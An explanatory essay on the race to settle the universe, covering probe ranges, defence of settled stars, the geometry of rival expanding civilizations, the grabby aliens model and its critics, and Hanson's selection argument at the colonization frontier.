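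The leader has to stop and refuel to keep up its speed, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Stuart Armstrong calculated for Sandberg's report that a probe that starts at 0.5c and never speeds up again reaches a distance of about 4 billion light-years. One that stops every billion years to speed up again reaches 7.5 billion, about as far as a probe that starts at 0.8c and coasts.

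In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what this kind of race means for groups that want to escape a stronger power. Such a group can flee at a large fraction of the speed of light, or expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. The stronger power can also expand in this way to occupy places where others might hide. Armstrong and colleagues think both flight and expansion would be fairly easy for any reasonably large spacefaring group, so the future of society in space may depend on who expands first.

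The horizon does not protect nearby settlers from pursuers. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so a pursuer could still reach a rival elsewhere in the Milky Way billions of years from now, and the first settlers would keep their stars only if they could defend them.

### Whether the first settlers can keep a star

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources from a group that has claimed them. His main reason is that the owners could threaten to destroy the resources if anyone invaded, so that the invader would have spent its own for nothing.

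This threat would not deter an invader that wanted to eliminate a rival rather than take its resources, as Sandberg acknowledges. It also has to be believable. Destroying everything in a star system takes a large industry, and settlers who care about their own future may not go through with it. If an invasion uses few resources compared with what a star system would provide, even a small chance that the defenders will give in could make an attack worthwhile.

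Physical defences may be more reliable. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who concludes that a well-prepared defender has a large advantage in a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. An attacker who fires a laser has to aim at where the target will be, using information that will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. Missiles can correct their course, but at 90% of the speed of light they give up to 250,000 years' warning, and a defender only has to push them slightly off course. Invasion fleets have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years.

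The defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. A missile travelling at 0.9c from ten light-years away arrives only 13 months after the light from its launch, and a laser's targeting information is 20 years old when the beam arrives, instead of five million. Planets and large structures in regular orbits would be easy to hit. Defenders would still have their industry nearby, while attackers would have to send everything across interstellar space.

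Forethought argues that if defence is much easier than attack, whoever first receives the stars could keep them indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups most powerful when settlement begins would get nearly everything. If governments auctioned the stars instead, the groups richest at that time would have the advantage.

However, the strong defender in Millidge's analysis has had time to build sensors, lasers and widely scattered habitats, which a newly landed probe lacks. In the race between 0.5c and 0.6c, the leader reaches a star 240 light-years away after 480 years, and the follower arrives 20 years later. If settlers need 20 years to build adequate defences, the leader's claims are secure only within 240 light-years rather than 300. Almost half of the volume within 300 light-years lies beyond 240, so the leader could lose nearly half of the stars it reached first.

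How long settlers stay vulnerable depends on how fast their industry grows. As in the race to build solar collectors, a follower that lands a year late could catch up by bringing a few times as much equipment if industry doubles every seven months, but catching up would be very hard if it doubles every month. A follower could also send missiles ahead of its settlers. Missiles don't need fuel for braking, so they can arrive sooner than a probe of the same launch weight.

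If two groups launched a few hours apart at the same top speed, the first would have no such period of growth before the second arrived. Even after a journey of thousands of years, the second group would land only a few hours later, before the first had built much.

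## Civilizations expanding from different places

Two civilizations that start from different stars each have an advantage close to home. Even a late starter can claim territory, as long as it launches before its rival's ships arrive. How much it gets depends on its rival's head start and the distance between the two stars.

### How two expanding spheres divide space

Suppose both civilizations spread in every direction at the same constant speed v, so that each one's territory grows as t³ until they meet. Each star goes to whoever reaches it first. The two start a distance D apart, and the earlier one has a head start of h years. A star at distance r1 from the earlier civilization and r2 from the later one goes to the later one if

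h + r2/v < r1/v

r1 − r2 > vh

The later civilization reaches a star first only if the star is closer to it than to its rival by more than vh, the distance the rival's ships travel during the head start. This difference can't exceed D, the distance between the two civilizations' homes. If vh is at least D, the later civilization therefore gets nothing, because its rival's ships reach its home by the time it can launch any of its own.

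If vh is smaller than D, the later civilization keeps a cone of space pointing away from its rival. For very distant stars, r1 − r2 is close to D·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the star's direction and the line from the earlier civilization to the later one. The later civilization wins the directions in which cos θ is larger than vh/D. Their share of the whole sky is

(1 − vh/D)/2

With D = 1,000 light-years, v = 0.5c and h = 1,000 years, the later civilization's share is 25%. Each extra century of head start lowers that share by 2.5 percentage points, so it reaches zero when the head start is 2,000 years. If the two had started 10,000 light-years apart with the same 1,000-year head start, the later civilization's share would have been 47.5%.

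In the 25% case, the two spheres touch 500 years after the later civilization starts. The earlier one then has a radius of 750 light-years and the later one 250, so the ratio of their volumes is 27:1. As both keep growing, the ratio falls towards 3:1 but no further, because the later civilization can't expand in the directions the earlier one has blocked.

### Surrounding a slower rival

A late starter that expands faster wins every star beyond the overtaking distance, so it can enclose the slower civilization's territory. Suppose the follower in the example travels at 0.6c instead of 0.5c. On the line between the two homes, the fronts meet 727 light-years from the leader's home. On the far side of the leader's home, the follower overtakes the leader at 8,000 light-years and completely surrounds it.

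This assumes that the follower's ships can fly straight through the leader's territory. If the leader can stop them, they have to go around its edge, as faster-growing mutants do in a bacterial colony. By the same geometry, they would completely surround the leader only at about 42,000 light-years.

Over longer distances, the expansion of the universe can prevent the ring from closing. If the distance and the head start in the example were a million times larger, the follower would have to overtake the leader about 8 billion light-years from the leader's home. But a front that sets out today and keeps up a speed of 0.5c can never get further than 7.7 billion light-years. The leader therefore reaches the limit of its range on the far side before the follower can cut it off.

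### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models a universe in which many civilizations expand like this. In this model, a civilization is "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and keeps other civilizations from arising there.

The argument for grabby aliens starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. Suppose evolution must complete n *hard steps*, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time T is then proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Many small stars last hundreds of times as long as the Sun, so we would expect most civilizations to appear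 around them, in the distant future. Grabby aliens would explain why we are here now, because by then they will have taken all the space where latecomers could have evolved.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power n.** When a planet does complete its hard steps in time, they are on average evenly spaced, however difficult each one is. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years long. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
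- **The rate at which grabby civilizations appear.** They assume that humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical one for a grabby civilization to start. This doesn't require humans to become grabby.
- **The expansion speed.** Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches in the sky, and we see none. Light from a civilization a billion light-years away arrives a billion years before its ships if they travel at 0.5c, but only 110 million years before them at 0.9c. If expansion is fast, there is little time in which anyone could see a civilization coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that speeds below a third of the speed of light are very unlikely and that the true speed is probably over half.

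Under these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humans start expanding, they will meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The earliest civilizations tend to get the largest territories, while late ones fit into the gaps between them. How large this advantage is depends on the power n. A higher n bunches the starting dates together, so civilizations meet sooner and each gets fewer galaxies. In one scenario with n = 6 and a speed of 0.5c, the middle half of the waiting times before a first meeting runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With n = 12 and a speed of 0.75c, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

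### Objections to the model

The hard steps may not exist. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that evolution may have had to wait for Earth's environment to change, for instance until animals could live there. Human evolution could then have taken billions of years without being improbable. The paper acknowledges that the usual candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced in time, as the model predicts, and doesn't claim to have disproved the model. But if the paper is right, the T^n rule loses its justification, and our early appearance is much less surprising.

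The astronomer David Kipping made a similar objection in a video. He added that planets around small, long-lived stars may not be habitable, in which case humans are not early. He also thinks no experiment could refute the model, because its aliens move too fast to see coming. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that ocean planets avoid many of the problems of small stars, and that people will learn how fast ships can go long before they meet any aliens. That would test the model's estimate of alien speed. The empty sky can't test that estimate, because Hanson and colleagues already used it to make the estimate.

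The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objected that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that the speed is inferred from data rather than assumed, and that promising designs already exist for 0.15c. But the model becomes implausible unless civilizations expand more than twice that fast. If nobody can go much faster than 0.15c, the model needs a different explanation for the empty sky.

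Tristan Cook questions the argument that humanity's early appearance is evidence for grabby aliens in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. In a simple version, half of all planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion. Our planet's age of only 4.5 billion years is then strong evidence for a single hard step, since with more steps almost all civilizations would appear late, on the long-lived planets. Hanson responds in Overcoming Bias' *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this holds only if no grabby aliens impose a deadline. A single hard step and a deadline both fit our date, so the date alone can't show that grabby aliens exist. The case for them depends on independent evidence that there were several hard steps and that long-lived planets are habitable.

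Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of the model but questions its assumption that expanding civilizations are highly visible. A survey for waste heat found no galaxies obviously dominated by civilizations that use large amounts of energy, but it would have missed civilizations that give off less heat. Hanson and colleagues allow that expansion may be hard to see. Aliens could then be expanding more slowly than the team estimates, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky where alien territory begins.

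### How full the universe could be

Large parts of the universe could be occupied even if there are no hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes only that expanding civilizations, or self-copying machines, appear at a constant rate after some starting date and spread at a constant speed u. In a universe that isn't expanding, a civilization that started s years ago has filled a sphere of volume (4π/3)·u³·s³. Let q be the number of new civilizations per unit of volume per year. Adding up all possible starting dates over T years gives the average number of fronts that would have reached any given place:

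X = (π/3)·q·u³·T⁴

The share of space that no front has reached is e^(−X). Fronts have reached half of space when X is 0.69 and 99.9% when X is 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the rate q turns a half-empty universe into an almost full one.

Kipping finds that half the universe would be occupied by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced a civilization that spread at a tenth of the speed of light. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. These figures account for cosmic expansion and assume a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

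Our own existence doesn't rule out a nearly full universe, because we could only have evolved in one of the remaining gaps. Kipping also considers the *self-indication assumption*, under which a hypothesis becomes more likely if it implies more observers. Few civilizations ever exist if they arise at too low a rate, but at too high a rate they leave no room for new ones. The number of observers is largest when 63% of the universe is taken. This calculation is rough and depends on a disputed rule of reasoning, so although its result is close to the 40% to 50% in the grabby aliens model, it only weakly supports that figure.

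The physicist S. Jay Olson had already developed a more detailed model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), where the rate at which expanders appear is based on the history of star and planet formation. In the standard scenario, they travel at 0.5c, and one currently appears every billion years in each empty cube of space 4.6 billion light-years on a side. Expanders would then fill about 88% of the universe today. A civilization that starts now ends up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, but a very early one gets hundreds of times more than that. Olson chose these inputs for convenience, so the 88% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

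In both models, how much space a type of civilization fills depends on its rate of appearance multiplied by the cube of its speed. A type that is ten times as fast can therefore be a thousand times as rare and claim as much in total. Olson compares expanders at 0.5c with others that travel at 0.01c but are 100,000 times as common. By this rule, the two types would take roughly equal shares of the universe, but the average slow civilization would get about a hundred-thousandth as much as the average fast one.

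The best strategy also depends on when a civilization starts. Olson compares one type that expands at 0.5c and takes 10 million years to put each region to use with another that expands at 0.52c and takes 100 million. By the overtaking formula, the faster type gets ahead only after about 1.2 billion light-years. Early civilizations can expand that far before they meet anyone, so they do better with the higher speed, while late ones soon meet neighbours and do better by putting regions to use sooner.

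### Which distances to settle first

Sandberg uses similar reasoning to advise a civilization that expects rivals. Nearby space is probably unclaimed, but most space is far away, and rivals will probably have taken it before the civilization's probes arrive. If there are λ rivals per unit of volume, Sandberg recommends concentrating on distances of around λ^(−1/3).

A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose all civilizations start at the same time and travel at the same speed. A civilization wins a star at distance r only if no rival lies within r of that star, which has a probability of e^(−(4π/3)λr³). The number of stars at distance r is proportional to r². Multiplying the two gives the expected gain, which peaks at

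r = (1/(2πλ))^(1/3) ≈ 0.54·λ^(−1/3)

If there is one rival per cubic billion light-years, the best distance is 540 million light-years. If all the rivals had a billion-year head start at 0.5c, that distance would fall to about 270 million light-years.

Nobody knows λ. If a civilization considers every order of magnitude of λ equally likely, Sandberg's formula gives equal priority to each doubling of distance, out to the reachability horizon. If rivals are so rare that the nearest one is probably beyond that horizon, there is probably no race with them.

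### What selection does at the frontier

Space may end up belonging to the lineages that are best at expanding, even if others would make better use of it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) analysed a wave of colonists who settle a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" to other stars. The colonies act independently and vary in what they want, nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, and the process lasts many generations.

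Suppose seeds fly at 0.5c and one in ten survives each ten light-years of travel. A colony can launch 10 seeds after 50 years, 1,000 after 100 years, or 10,000 after 200 years. The table compares four strategies.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance to next star | Average number of survivors | Speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 light-years | 1 | 0.14c |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 light-years | 10 | 0.14c |
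| 100 | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 1 | 0.19c |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 1 | 0.14c |

The third lineage loses 999 of every 1,000 seeds and never increases its numbers at the frontier, but after 10,000 years it is almost 450 light-years ahead of the others, which find the stars in front of them taken. The second lineage falls behind even though it multiplies tenfold each generation. Any lineage with more than one survivor per colony could get ahead by sending its seeds further or launching them sooner. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, exactly one seed per colony survives on average.

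The same pressure works against colonists who want to use their resources for anything else. If a colony in the third lineage kept 90% for its own purposes, it could launch only 100 seeds. That would be enough for one to survive a trip of 20 light-years, and the lineage would slow to 0.14c. But if a new design halved the rate of loss, one seed in 32 would survive the 30-light-year trip instead of one in 1,000, so a colony would do well to use up to 32 times as many resources on each seed.

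Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Colonists at the frontier use whatever allows fast growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Those who fall behind have inherited the same priorities, so they try to catch up. A region that colonists have passed through could therefore look almost untouched, unlike the visibly altered territory in Hanson's later model of grabby aliens.

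Slower colonists could follow and use what the first wave left. A second wave spreading from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed covers about half as much volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. Hanson acknowledges that the 1998 model largely leaves out both such waves and agreements between colonies.

Sandberg doubts that selection would have enough time to work. Selection needs many generations, but a civilization could spread in only two steps, by sending probes directly from one solar system to every galaxy it can reach and then from there to the stars inside each galaxy. If a lineage instead spread in jumps of 30 light-years, it would need more than 250 million generations to travel 7.7 billion light-years.

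Fast expansion also needs only a small part of the available resources. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system, partly converted into energy, could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (Sandberg gives a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even faster expansion would still need only a small part, because the volume a civilization can harvest grows with the cube of its radius. Using far more makes sense only if most probes are lost on the way or if rivals with the same top speed are racing each other.

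Whether Hanson or Sandberg is right depends mainly on how many probes survive a long trip. If only one in ten survived each ten light-years of travel, a jump of 1,000 light-years would take 10^100 probes, and colonists would have to move in short steps. Sandberg expects that shields could protect probes from most interstellar dust at moderately relativistic speeds, which would make long jumps practical.

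Long jumps don't entirely remove the danger of waste. Sandberg warns that groups can't enforce agreements once they are far apart, so they would have to settle the rules before they leave. By one estimate, resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much if civilizations saved them for the far future, and early conflicts could destroy that value.
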